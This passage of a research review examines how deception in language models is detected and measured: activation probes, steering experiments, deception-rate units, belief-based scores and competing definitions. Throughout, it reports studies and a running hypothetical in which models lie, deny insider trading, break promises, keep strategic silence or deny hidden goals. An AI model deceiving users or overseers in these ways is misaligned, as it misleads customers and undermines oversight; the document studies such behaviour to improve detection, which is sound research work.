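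Text can affect the move only through activations, so these results don't mean that the text controls the move and the activations don't. A transplanted piece of reasoning changes the activations at every layer for every token in it, whereas the patch changed activations for only 12 tokens. More likely, the move depends on information spread along the reasoning, which the network uses again when it answers. Okcu and colleagues point out that they had no steering direction known to work on this model, so their methods may have been too weak. They conclude only that these edits didn't reliably control the move, and leave open whether the network uses the information.

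### One readable signal that does nothing and one that works

The toy example of a component that later layers ignore has a counterpart in a real network. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied how certain Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is about its next token. They measured this with entropy,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

where *p*ᵥ is the probability of token *v*. Entropy is zero when the network is sure of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. They sorted activations by the entropy of the prediction that followed and averaged those with similar values. The averages lay in order along a curve, so anyone could read the entropy from an activation's position.

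They then steered the network towards 20 points on this curve, whose entropies ranged from 0 to 0.93 nats (units based on natural logarithms). If the network used the signal to set its certainty, steering towards a point with higher entropy would raise the output entropy by a similar amount, giving a slope of about 1. The slopes were 0.011 for chat text and 0.035 for web text. Over the whole range, the output entropy moved by 0.04 and 0.06 nats, respectively.

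A second signal, which tracks how improbable the latest token was according to the network's own previous prediction (its "surprise"), behaved differently. Steering towards high surprise raised the output entropy and steering towards low surprise reduced it, by roughly the size of the step. Some of the contrast may come from the number of layers, because the researchers steered layers 4 to 20 for entropy and layers 0 to 39 for surprise. Even so, both signals were easy to read, and the researchers could not have told from reading them that one would have much less effect. A probe that flags the sales agent's denials in advance could likewise have found a by-product of the decision.

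### A policy at every layer

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, treat every layer of a network as having its own policy. A network normally turns only its final activation into probabilities for the next token. The paper applies the same map to the activation at every layer and calls each resulting distribution over tokens an internal layer policy. In the Llama and Qwen models studied, the early layers spread probability widely over tokens, while the top layers put nearly all of it on one. The distributions narrow abruptly in Llama's last three layers and gradually in Qwen.

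They also trained these internal policies. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, they began reinforcement learning on reasoning problems by adjusting the distribution at layer 6, and later trained the final output. The activations at layer 6 became more like those of the top layers, but training layer 6 for too long made the model's overall predictions worse.

An intermediate layer's distribution is formally a policy, since it maps the text so far to probabilities for what comes next, but the sampler draws only from the final layer's distribution. If layer 6 favoured "no accidents" and the final layer favoured an admission, the customer would read an admission. Layer 6's policy matters to her only to the extent that changing that layer's activation changes the words she reads.

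### When an activation counts as the decision

An activation can serve as the decision variable only if it meets three conditions. Researchers must be able to set it to other values, and doing so must change the behaviour in question. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the rule that produces the activation must also respond when the activation's consequences change, and stop responding when the activation can no longer affect those consequences.

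The definition of intention compares the agent's decision with a reference set of alternatives. Anyone with the weights can set an activation to any value, but not every value is a sensible alternative. An activation pushed twelve times the usual distance, for example, may be one that no prompt would produce. Merrill and Srivastava avoid this problem by copying their replacement values from honest continuations, since the network does produce those values in that situation. Their steering test also meets the requirement about behaviour, because changing the same heads made the model less likely to go on to deceive.

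The requirement about consequences is harder to test in a network with frozen weights. Retraining the network under different rewards is a weak test, because training can adapt almost any layer that affects the reward. For a deployed model, a more informative test is to change what the prompt implies about the consequences and see whether the activation changes.

Shkolnikov came closest to doing this for deception. In his main scenario, adapted from an earlier experiment with GPT-4, the model plays Alpha, an automated trader that has traded on a secret tip about a merger. Someone asks whether non-public information reached Alpha before the announcement. In one version, Alpha's manager Amy already knows about the tip, and in the other she knows only what Alpha reports. A denial can mislead her only in the second version. With the payoff held neutral, Gemma's preference for denial was 33 percentage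 points higher when Amy didn't know about the tip, and Qwen's was 13 points higher.

The effect was much larger when he phrased the questions positively, with differences of 59 and 25 points, than when he phrased them negatively, with differences of 8 points and 1 point. So the models' preferences respond to whether a denial could mislead, but a verdict based on the size of the response would change with the phrasing.

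Shkolnikov measured the probabilities of the two answers before any sampling and did not look at internal layers. The last activation before the answer determines those probabilities, so the experiment shows that this activation responds to the consequences of a denial. That activation is hard to distinguish from the answer itself, though, so the result doesn't support placing the decision any earlier.

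The response to money was less clear. When Shkolnikov told Alpha to maximise returns, Gemma's preference for denial rose by 12 points if denial preserved the gains and by 3 points if denial forfeited them. Qwen's rose by 9 and 4 points respectively. An agent that denied the tip to keep the money should have become less willing to deny it when denial cost money. He treats this comparison as exploratory because the models failed his checks that they had registered the payoffs correctly.

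The table shows which of these conditions each study tested.

| Study | What the researchers read | Effect of changing activations | Response to changed consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Whether the model will call a tool | 11% to 79% of choices changed at the strongest setting | No test |
| Okcu and colleagues | How settled the move is | Steering did no better than a random direction; replacing 12 tokens' activations worked in 20.8% of cases | No test |
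| Asvin G. and Lindsey | Output entropy | Almost none | No test |
| Merrill and Srivastava | Whether a sentence commits the model to deception | Deception fell from 63.0% to 51.9% | No test |
| Shkolnikov | Preference for a false denial | No test | Yes for what the recipient knows; unsettled for payoffs |

The two parts of the evidence on deception therefore come from different studies of different models, and I know of no study that has tested both on the same activation. For the sales agent, researchers could start at the commitment sentence and look for activations that differ between runs that deny the accident and runs that admit it. They would copy the values from an admission into a run heading for a denial and resample the rest of the run. Then they would add a note to the prompt saying that the customer has already read the car's history report, which removes most of the benefit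 of lying, and check whether the activations move towards their values in honest runs.

The last step would be to tell the agent that a human colleague will write the reply, so nothing it drafts will reach the customer, and again compare the activations on prompts with and without the note. If the activations are the decision, the note should no longer change them. If it still does, they represent what the customer knows, which would make them an observation.

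### When an activation counts as an observation

An observation must be available to the agent when it decides, but the agent may ignore it. A sales agent that denies every accident still observes the records. So an activation can count as an observation even if changing it doesn't change the reply. It must carry the information, come before the decision in the computation, and be available to later parts of the network. Researchers can test this availability by changing the activation and checking whether anything the agent does changes, such as how it fills in the dealer's internal form. Under the behavioural account, the agent has a belief only if the decision itself also responds to the information.

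By this standard, the maze results leave the agent's observations uncertain. Before the reasoning, probes always detected whether the agent held the key, but Okcu and colleagues did not edit the activations that carried this information, so the results don't show that the agent's moves depended on them. Direct questions add a little evidence. In three cases the agent tried to walk into a wall, although the model correctly reported that the way was blocked when the researchers asked separately. The network could therefore work out that the way was blocked, but the researchers caution that a question may draw out information that the network did not use when it chose the move.

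Their reports also show that the moves followed the beliefs only loosely. The preferred move changed 682 times in the reasoning they examined this way, but at least one of the six reported facts about the maze switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases.

Asvin G. and Lindsey give the clearest evidence that an activation serves as an observation. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct open-ended prompts, such as one to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, then asked it whether researchers had written the beginning of its answer. The trained assistant tends to settle on a topic before writing the first word. The researchers suspected that the network stores this plan in its activations at the user's question and later compares it with the answer.

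To test this, the researchers left the text unchanged and replaced the stored vectors through which later tokens read the user's question. The replacements came from a matching question about one particular topic, such as haggis. In all eight subjects tested, there was some point at which the swap led the model to say wrongly that someone else had begun its answer. The researchers also ran the test in reverse, on answers they really had begun. In five subjects, the model originally gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that its answer had been started for it. After a swap that made the stored plan match the answer, the probability fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict.

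The model's verdicts changed with the swap, even though the text was identical. If the model observed only text, it would have observed the same thing both times, so for this judgement the observation is the activation at the user's question.

The same swap would help explain the false answers in the 20 conversations where the sales agent misread the record. Researchers could leave the record's text in place and replace the activations at its tokens with those from a record that the network reads correctly as an accident. If the agent then admits the accident, the false answer came from the misreading, and the activation is the better choice for the observation. If it still denies the accident to the customer but now reports it on the internal form, the information reached the agent, and it would have lied even without the misreading.

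## What is counted in recorded conversations: messages, answers or episodes

Activation experiments require access to a model's weights. An auditor of a deployed agent often has only the recorded conversations, and usually summarizes them as a deception rate. That rate depends on whether the auditor counts messages, answers or episodes.

### Several rates for the same conversations

Suppose an auditor has 100 conversations, each with ten messages from the sales agent. In 20 of the conversations, the agent makes one false statement about an accident, and in 12 of those 20 it later corrects itself.

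| What the auditor counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| False messages | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |
| Conversations with a false message | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Conversations with a false message and no correction | 8 of 100 | 8% |
| Conversations in which the customer acted on the false message | 13 of 100 | 13% |

The last row assumes that all eight customers who heard no correction acted on the false statement, and that five of the other 12 acted before the correction arrived. It is the closest of the four rows to the formal definition of deception, because a customer who made a decision based on the false statement was still deceived, even if the correction came later.

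The auditor could also count only the conversations in which the agent had something to hide. If 40 of the 100 cars had an accident on record, the agent lied in half the conversations where a lie was possible.

A rate per message doesn't determine a rate per conversation. If each message had an independent 2% chance of being false, about 18% of ten-message conversations would contain a falsehood, and about 64% of fifty-message conversations would. If 100 ten-message conversations contained 20 false messages, all in the same five conversations, the rate per message would still be 2%, but only 5% of conversations would contain a falsehood.

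### Attempts within a long task

In *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), language models worked through 14 linked consulting tasks. A second model acted as supervisor and could send work back, allowing up to three attempts per task. Random events, such as an investor's ultimatum, added pressure. After each run, a third model read the whole history and flagged the attempts it judged deceptive.

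The deception rate was the share of attempts flagged, averaged over 20 runs. Among 11 models, nearly all from 2025, it ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for a version of DeepSeek V3. Counting runs with at least one flag would hide most of this difference. With at least 14 attempts per run, and if flags were independent, that count would include 97% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs and practically all of DeepSeek's. The true shares of runs are likely to be somewhat lower because flags probably cluster. Xu and colleagues describe "chains of deception" in which one misstatement leads to the next.

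How much text the judging model reads also affects the measured rate of deception, even if the unit counted stays the same. When the model read the whole history, it found 7.1% more deceptive cases than when it read only the step after each event. Up to 12.6% of the extra cases were omissions or misstatements that came several turns after the event.

Xu and colleagues also note that GPT-4o deceived in 29.3% of cases on an earlier single-turn benchmark and in 63.7% of attempts in their simulation. They attribute the gap to sustained pressure, but the two tests differ in their tasks, their judges and what they count, so the length of the interaction isn't the only possible explanation. Readers who want to compare a developer's published rate for a new model with another rate likewise need to know the denominator of each and how the judges treated falsehoods that the model later retracted.

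### Labels that depend on the last reply

Some datasets label a whole conversation by its ending. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) built a collection of 163,016 labelled transcripts for training lie detectors. Under their definition, a transcript contains a "knowing falsehood" if the model's final reply includes a statement the model believes is false. They made about three quarters of the transcripts by taking conversations from existing datasets and adding a question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a reply.

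A model that lies and then admits it when asked therefore counts as honest, while one that tells the truth and then falsely says it lied counts as stating a falsehood.

This definition, applied directly to the 100 sales conversations, would count only those whose last message is false. If the false messages were spread evenly over the ten positions, it would count about two. If the auditor added a final question about accuracy, the 12 agents that had corrected themselves would presumably admit the error. If the other eight insisted that everything they had said was true, the rate would be 8%.

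The labels also require a view about what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact: the conversation clearly shows it, the model states it when the pressure to lie is removed, or the model had to learn it in training. Their training data relies mainly on the first, because the label then doesn't depend on which model is being tested. For the sales agent, this means treating the record as the observation. All 100 denials in the earlier example would then count as knowing falsehoods, including the 20 in which the network misread the record.

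They estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong. They measured this against the judgement of another language model that used a similar definition, so the estimate can't reveal cases in which the tested model had misread its context.

### False promises and silence

Deception doesn't always consist of a false message. In *The Structure of Deception*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Shi (2026) studied groups of language models under three sets of rules. In one-shot games, every player had to announce its move before making it. In repeated games, each player planned privately, made a public announcement and then chose its move. In a simulation of resource gathering, the models had goals written as stories and could communicate without a fixed procedure.

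For most broken promises in the one-shot games, the model's reasoning showed no sign that it was aware of deceiving anyone. In the repeated games, most deception was planned, with the model making commitments it never meant to keep.

No single message can establish that a commitment was false when the model made it. Suppose a player announces that it will cooperate and then defects. The announcement was a lie if the player already planned to defect, but not if it planned to cooperate and later changed its mind. The public record is the same in both cases, so a judge needs the private plan, the announcement and the move together. The planned correction poses the same problem in reverse, since there too the messages alone didn't show what the agent had intended at the start.

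In the simulation, most of the planned deception was strategic silence, where an agent kept quiet about something it knew. Shi concludes that classifying messages one by one cannot detect this, because there is no message to classify. If the sales agent said nothing about a recorded accident in five more of the 100 conversations, and the customers bought the cars, the rate of false messages would still be 2%.

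Shi also found that total lying rates hid quite different patterns of deception. For the one-shot games, the thesis therefore reports how often models broke a promise when they had a relevant opportunity to gain from it.

### Scoring what the listener believes

Another way to include silence is to measure the listener. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, simulated conversations in which one model tried to persuade another, for example to view a house or donate to a charity. A model then estimated the listener's beliefs about several yes-or-no facts before the conversation and after each of the speaker's messages. Their score, "belief misalignment", is

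$$R = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b^{\,n} \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b^{\,0} \rVert_1\Big),$$

where φ lists the true answers, *b*⁰ and *b*ⁿ are the listener's beliefs before the first message and after the last, and *n* is the number of the speaker's messages. With yes-or-no beliefs, each term in the brackets is the number of facts the listener has wrong.

The readings between the first and the last cancel out, so the score depends only on those two. Abdulhai and colleagues compare it with an older score, "deceptive regret", which adds up every change in the listener's beliefs, whether towards the truth or away from it, and also divides by *n*. The table applies both scores to a ten-message conversation about one fact, the accident, with a customer who believes whatever the agent last told her.

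| What the agent does | What the customer believes at first | Belief misalignment | Deceptive regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the accident | There was an accident | 0 | 0 |
| Denies it | There was an accident | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Denies it, then corrects itself | There was an accident | 0 | 0.2 |
| Admits the accident | The car is sound | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Denies it | The car is sound | 0 | 0 |
| Denies it, then corrects itself | The car is sound | −0.1 | 0.1 |

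Belief misalignment gives a corrected lie the same score as an honest answer, even if the customer acted on the lie. It also doesn't penalize a lie that maintains an existing false belief. Deceptive regret does register the corrected lie in the third row. But it gives the same score, 0.1, to an agent that honestly corrects a customer's mistaken belief and to one that talks a customer out of a true belief and never corrects the lie. In an example from Abdulhai and colleagues, a seller who answers every question about a house truthfully gets a regret of 2, on a scale that generally runs from 0 to 2.5.

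Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of the dialogues were. Belief misalignment had the highest correlation with their ratings, at 0.79, followed by deceptive regret at 0.74 and the share of messages that a model judged deceptive at 0.67. This order is uncertain, because the 95% interval around 0.79 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87 if each dialogue counts once.

The score relies on two readings, so an error in either can determine it. In one example, a charity worker talks at length about a planned community kitchen and leaves out the charity's weaknesses. None of the messages counts as deceptive, but the conversation scores 0.25. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute this to the donor being led to believe that the charity had already helped 100 children, but in the beliefs they list, the donor believed this before the worker had written anything. Just before the last message, the donor's beliefs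 were the same as at the start, so the score would have been 0. It rose because in the final reading the donor suddenly doubts the kitchen and believes that the charity has high administrative costs. The score is therefore not evidence that the worker's omissions were deceptive, though they may well have been.

The published figures also differ in their units. The headline result, that models deceive in about 26% of dialogue turns, matches the average share of deceptive messages over the four tasks. The average belief misalignment over the same tasks is 0.43, but this is a distance rescaled to run from 0 to 1, not a share. In the house task, the raw scores generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling is linear over that range, a buyer whose beliefs were as accurate at the end as at the start would score 0.67. The average for that task was 0.42, which would mean that buyers usually ended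 up better informed than they began.

Abdulhai and colleagues then used the score as a penalty in reinforcement learning. Average misalignment in the house task fell to 0.11, against 0.49 for a comparable model with ordinary instruction training. Because the score leaves out everything between the first and last beliefs, this training does not discourage a lie that the model later corrects.

### From token scores to a verdict on an answer

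Lie detectors based on activations start from a much smaller unit than a message, the token. A probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, can score each token. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) shows such scores for pairs of answers with the same words, one written under an honest persona and one under a deceptive persona. To judge a whole answer, a researcher has to combine the scores, and the method can change the verdict. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens, of which five score 0.9 and the rest 0.1, and the detector flags answers at 0.5 or above. The detector flags this answer if it uses the highest score, 0.9, but not if it uses the mean, 0.18.

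| How the scores are combined | Result | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 50 | 0.18 | No |
| Maximum | 0.90 | Yes |
| Mean without the last five tokens, if the high scores come earlier | 0.19 | No |
| Mean without the last five tokens, if these have the high scores | 0.10 | No |
| Weighted mean, with 60% of the weight on the five high scores | 0.58 | Yes |

The mean depends on how much else the agent writes. If five tokens score 0.9, the mean reaches 0.5 only when the answer has ten tokens or fewer, so the detector would miss a denial surrounded by a friendly paragraph. The maximum instead produces more false alarms as the text gets longer. If each token of an honest answer has an independent 1% chance of a stray high score, the detector flags about 40% of honest 50-token answers and about 99% of honest 500-token conversations.

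A weighted mean can avoid both problems if the weights fall on the right tokens. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, one type of probe learns the weights, which are never negative and add up to one. How well it works on new conversations depends on whether the tokens that mattered in training matter there too.

Researchers face the same choice when they average over many answers. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), which studies token probabilities rather than activations, takes the average or most extreme value within each response, then weights all responses equally so that long answers don't dominate the result. Instructing models to state falsehoods changed their token-level uncertainty in some cases, but whether it rose or fell depended on the model.

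Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes on short factual statements. Each statement appeared twice, once with a system prompt telling the model to be honest and once with a system prompt telling it to be deceptive. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of the response except the last five. For "The blue whale is the largest mammal", this removes the word that makes the statement true, so the probe has to rely on how the prompt changed the activations.

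The rule assumes that the intention to deceive is present before the false word appears. As with the tool-call probes, these probes might score well on the pairs only because the network encodes the content of the prompt. Natarajan and colleagues therefore tested them on ten other datasets, in which the model had written its own honest and deceptive answers.

They report AUC, the same ranking score that Merrill and Srivastava used for their classifiers, on which guessing scores 0.5. With the standard pair of prompts, the average was 0.689, with results ranging from 0.374 to 0.984. The best single probe, which they chose on separate data, averaged 0.721. When they picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results, the average rose to 0.797, but nobody could make that choice in advance. Probes trained on examples from the test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten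 datasets.

The 0.374 came from MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers when asked for its belief. Many of its scenarios give the model a role in which a lie would be useful. In one, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and a customer asks whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react when the model departs from what its role requires, even by telling the truth.

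They also trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of tokens only 0.6%. This is consistent with the calculation above, because the five token options they compared differed in which tokens to include, and none used the maximum. AUC also measures only how a probe ranks answers. Lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, but it can move all the deceptive answers below a fixed threshold.

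Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of the problem by asking the model a direct question at the end. Their simplest probes read only the last token of the final reply, while the others combine all the tokens of the final question and reply. They can also insert "Yes" and "No" as alternative replies and use the difference between the two scores, which removes any bias from the rest of the conversation. But the detector scores the model's account of its earlier conduct, so it tests a different decision from the original lie.

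### Whether deception requires a belief in the deceiver

There is also a dispute about whether an auditor needs to know anything about the speaker's internal states before counting a statement as deceptive.

Behavioural definitions leave out the speaker's beliefs and desires. Thormann discusses two from 2025 in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*. Tarsney calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move the listener's beliefs away from those she would hold with all the relevant information and enough time to think. Dung says a system is capable of deception if it can cause false beliefs, and does so because those beliefs help it reach its goals. Dung uses "goals" loosely, for whatever usefully predicts the system's behaviour.

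One practical argument for behavioural definitions is that they can be applied without settling whether language models have beliefs or intentions, which philosophers dispute. Tarsney adds that a system able to talk consumers into buying a harmful product is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head".

Thormann's main objection is that these definitions count honest errors as deception. In his example, a model has learned, wrongly, from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists. It tells a user that the emoji exists and supports the claim with a link. The answer matches what the model represents as true, but it is deceptive by Tarsney's definition because a fully informed user would not believe it. It can also be deceptive by Dung's definition if convincing answers help the model please its users.

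The objection affects the sales agent's rate. If six of its 20 false messages accurately repeated an incorrect record, all 20 would still count as deceptive under Tarsney's definition, or 2% of messages. Excluding those six leaves 14, or 1.4%.

Thormann's other arguments concern hallucinations and learned reflexes. Researchers usually distinguish these from strategic deception, but behavioural definitions can include them. He also argues that a system that represents what its listener believes poses a greater risk because it can adapt its lies to that listener.

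His alternative uses weaker versions of belief and desire. A system has them if its internal states work together to bring about what it "desires" when what it "believes" is true, at least as a tendency, and if changing either state would change its behaviour. Training or design must also have produced the states for that purpose. Even a thermostat qualifies, although it fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency. A system strategically deceives a person if it causes the person to believe something false, "believes" the opposite, and acts because it "desires" the person's false belief and "believes" that its behaviour will produce it.

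Thormann's condition on belief is stricter than the one in the formal definition that Sahbane and colleagues use, which requires only that the sender does not believe the falsehood. An agent that denies every accident and has no internal state that tracks accidents can meet their condition but not Thormann's. If the agent's network represents the accident it denies, the agent meets Thormann's condition.

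The two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Dung agrees that if a system has beliefs, those beliefs matter more for deception than whether a falsehood serves its goals. Thormann acknowledges that neither Dung nor Tarsney set out to define strategic deception. In reply to Tarsney, he accepts that a persuasive system can be dangerous whatever happens inside it, but expects his definition to identify such systems with fewer false alarms. He has no data on this and concedes that nobody has yet shown that the candidate "beliefs" and "desires" in language models work together as he requires.

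An experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues illustrates why internal evidence could matter. They compared two models, only one of which had acquired a particular hidden goal in training. Both denied having the goal, in transcripts with the same structure. A probe trained on their dataset identified 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. A behavioural definition can also separate the two denials, since only one is false, but an auditor with only the transcripts could not apply it.

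The probe still detects a falsehood rather than a plan to mislead. Thormann proposes a more direct test that looks at the last token of a deceptive answer for a representation of the listener acquiring a false belief, then checks whether disrupting that representation makes the model worse at deceiving. This test might miss a decision that formed earlier in the answer.
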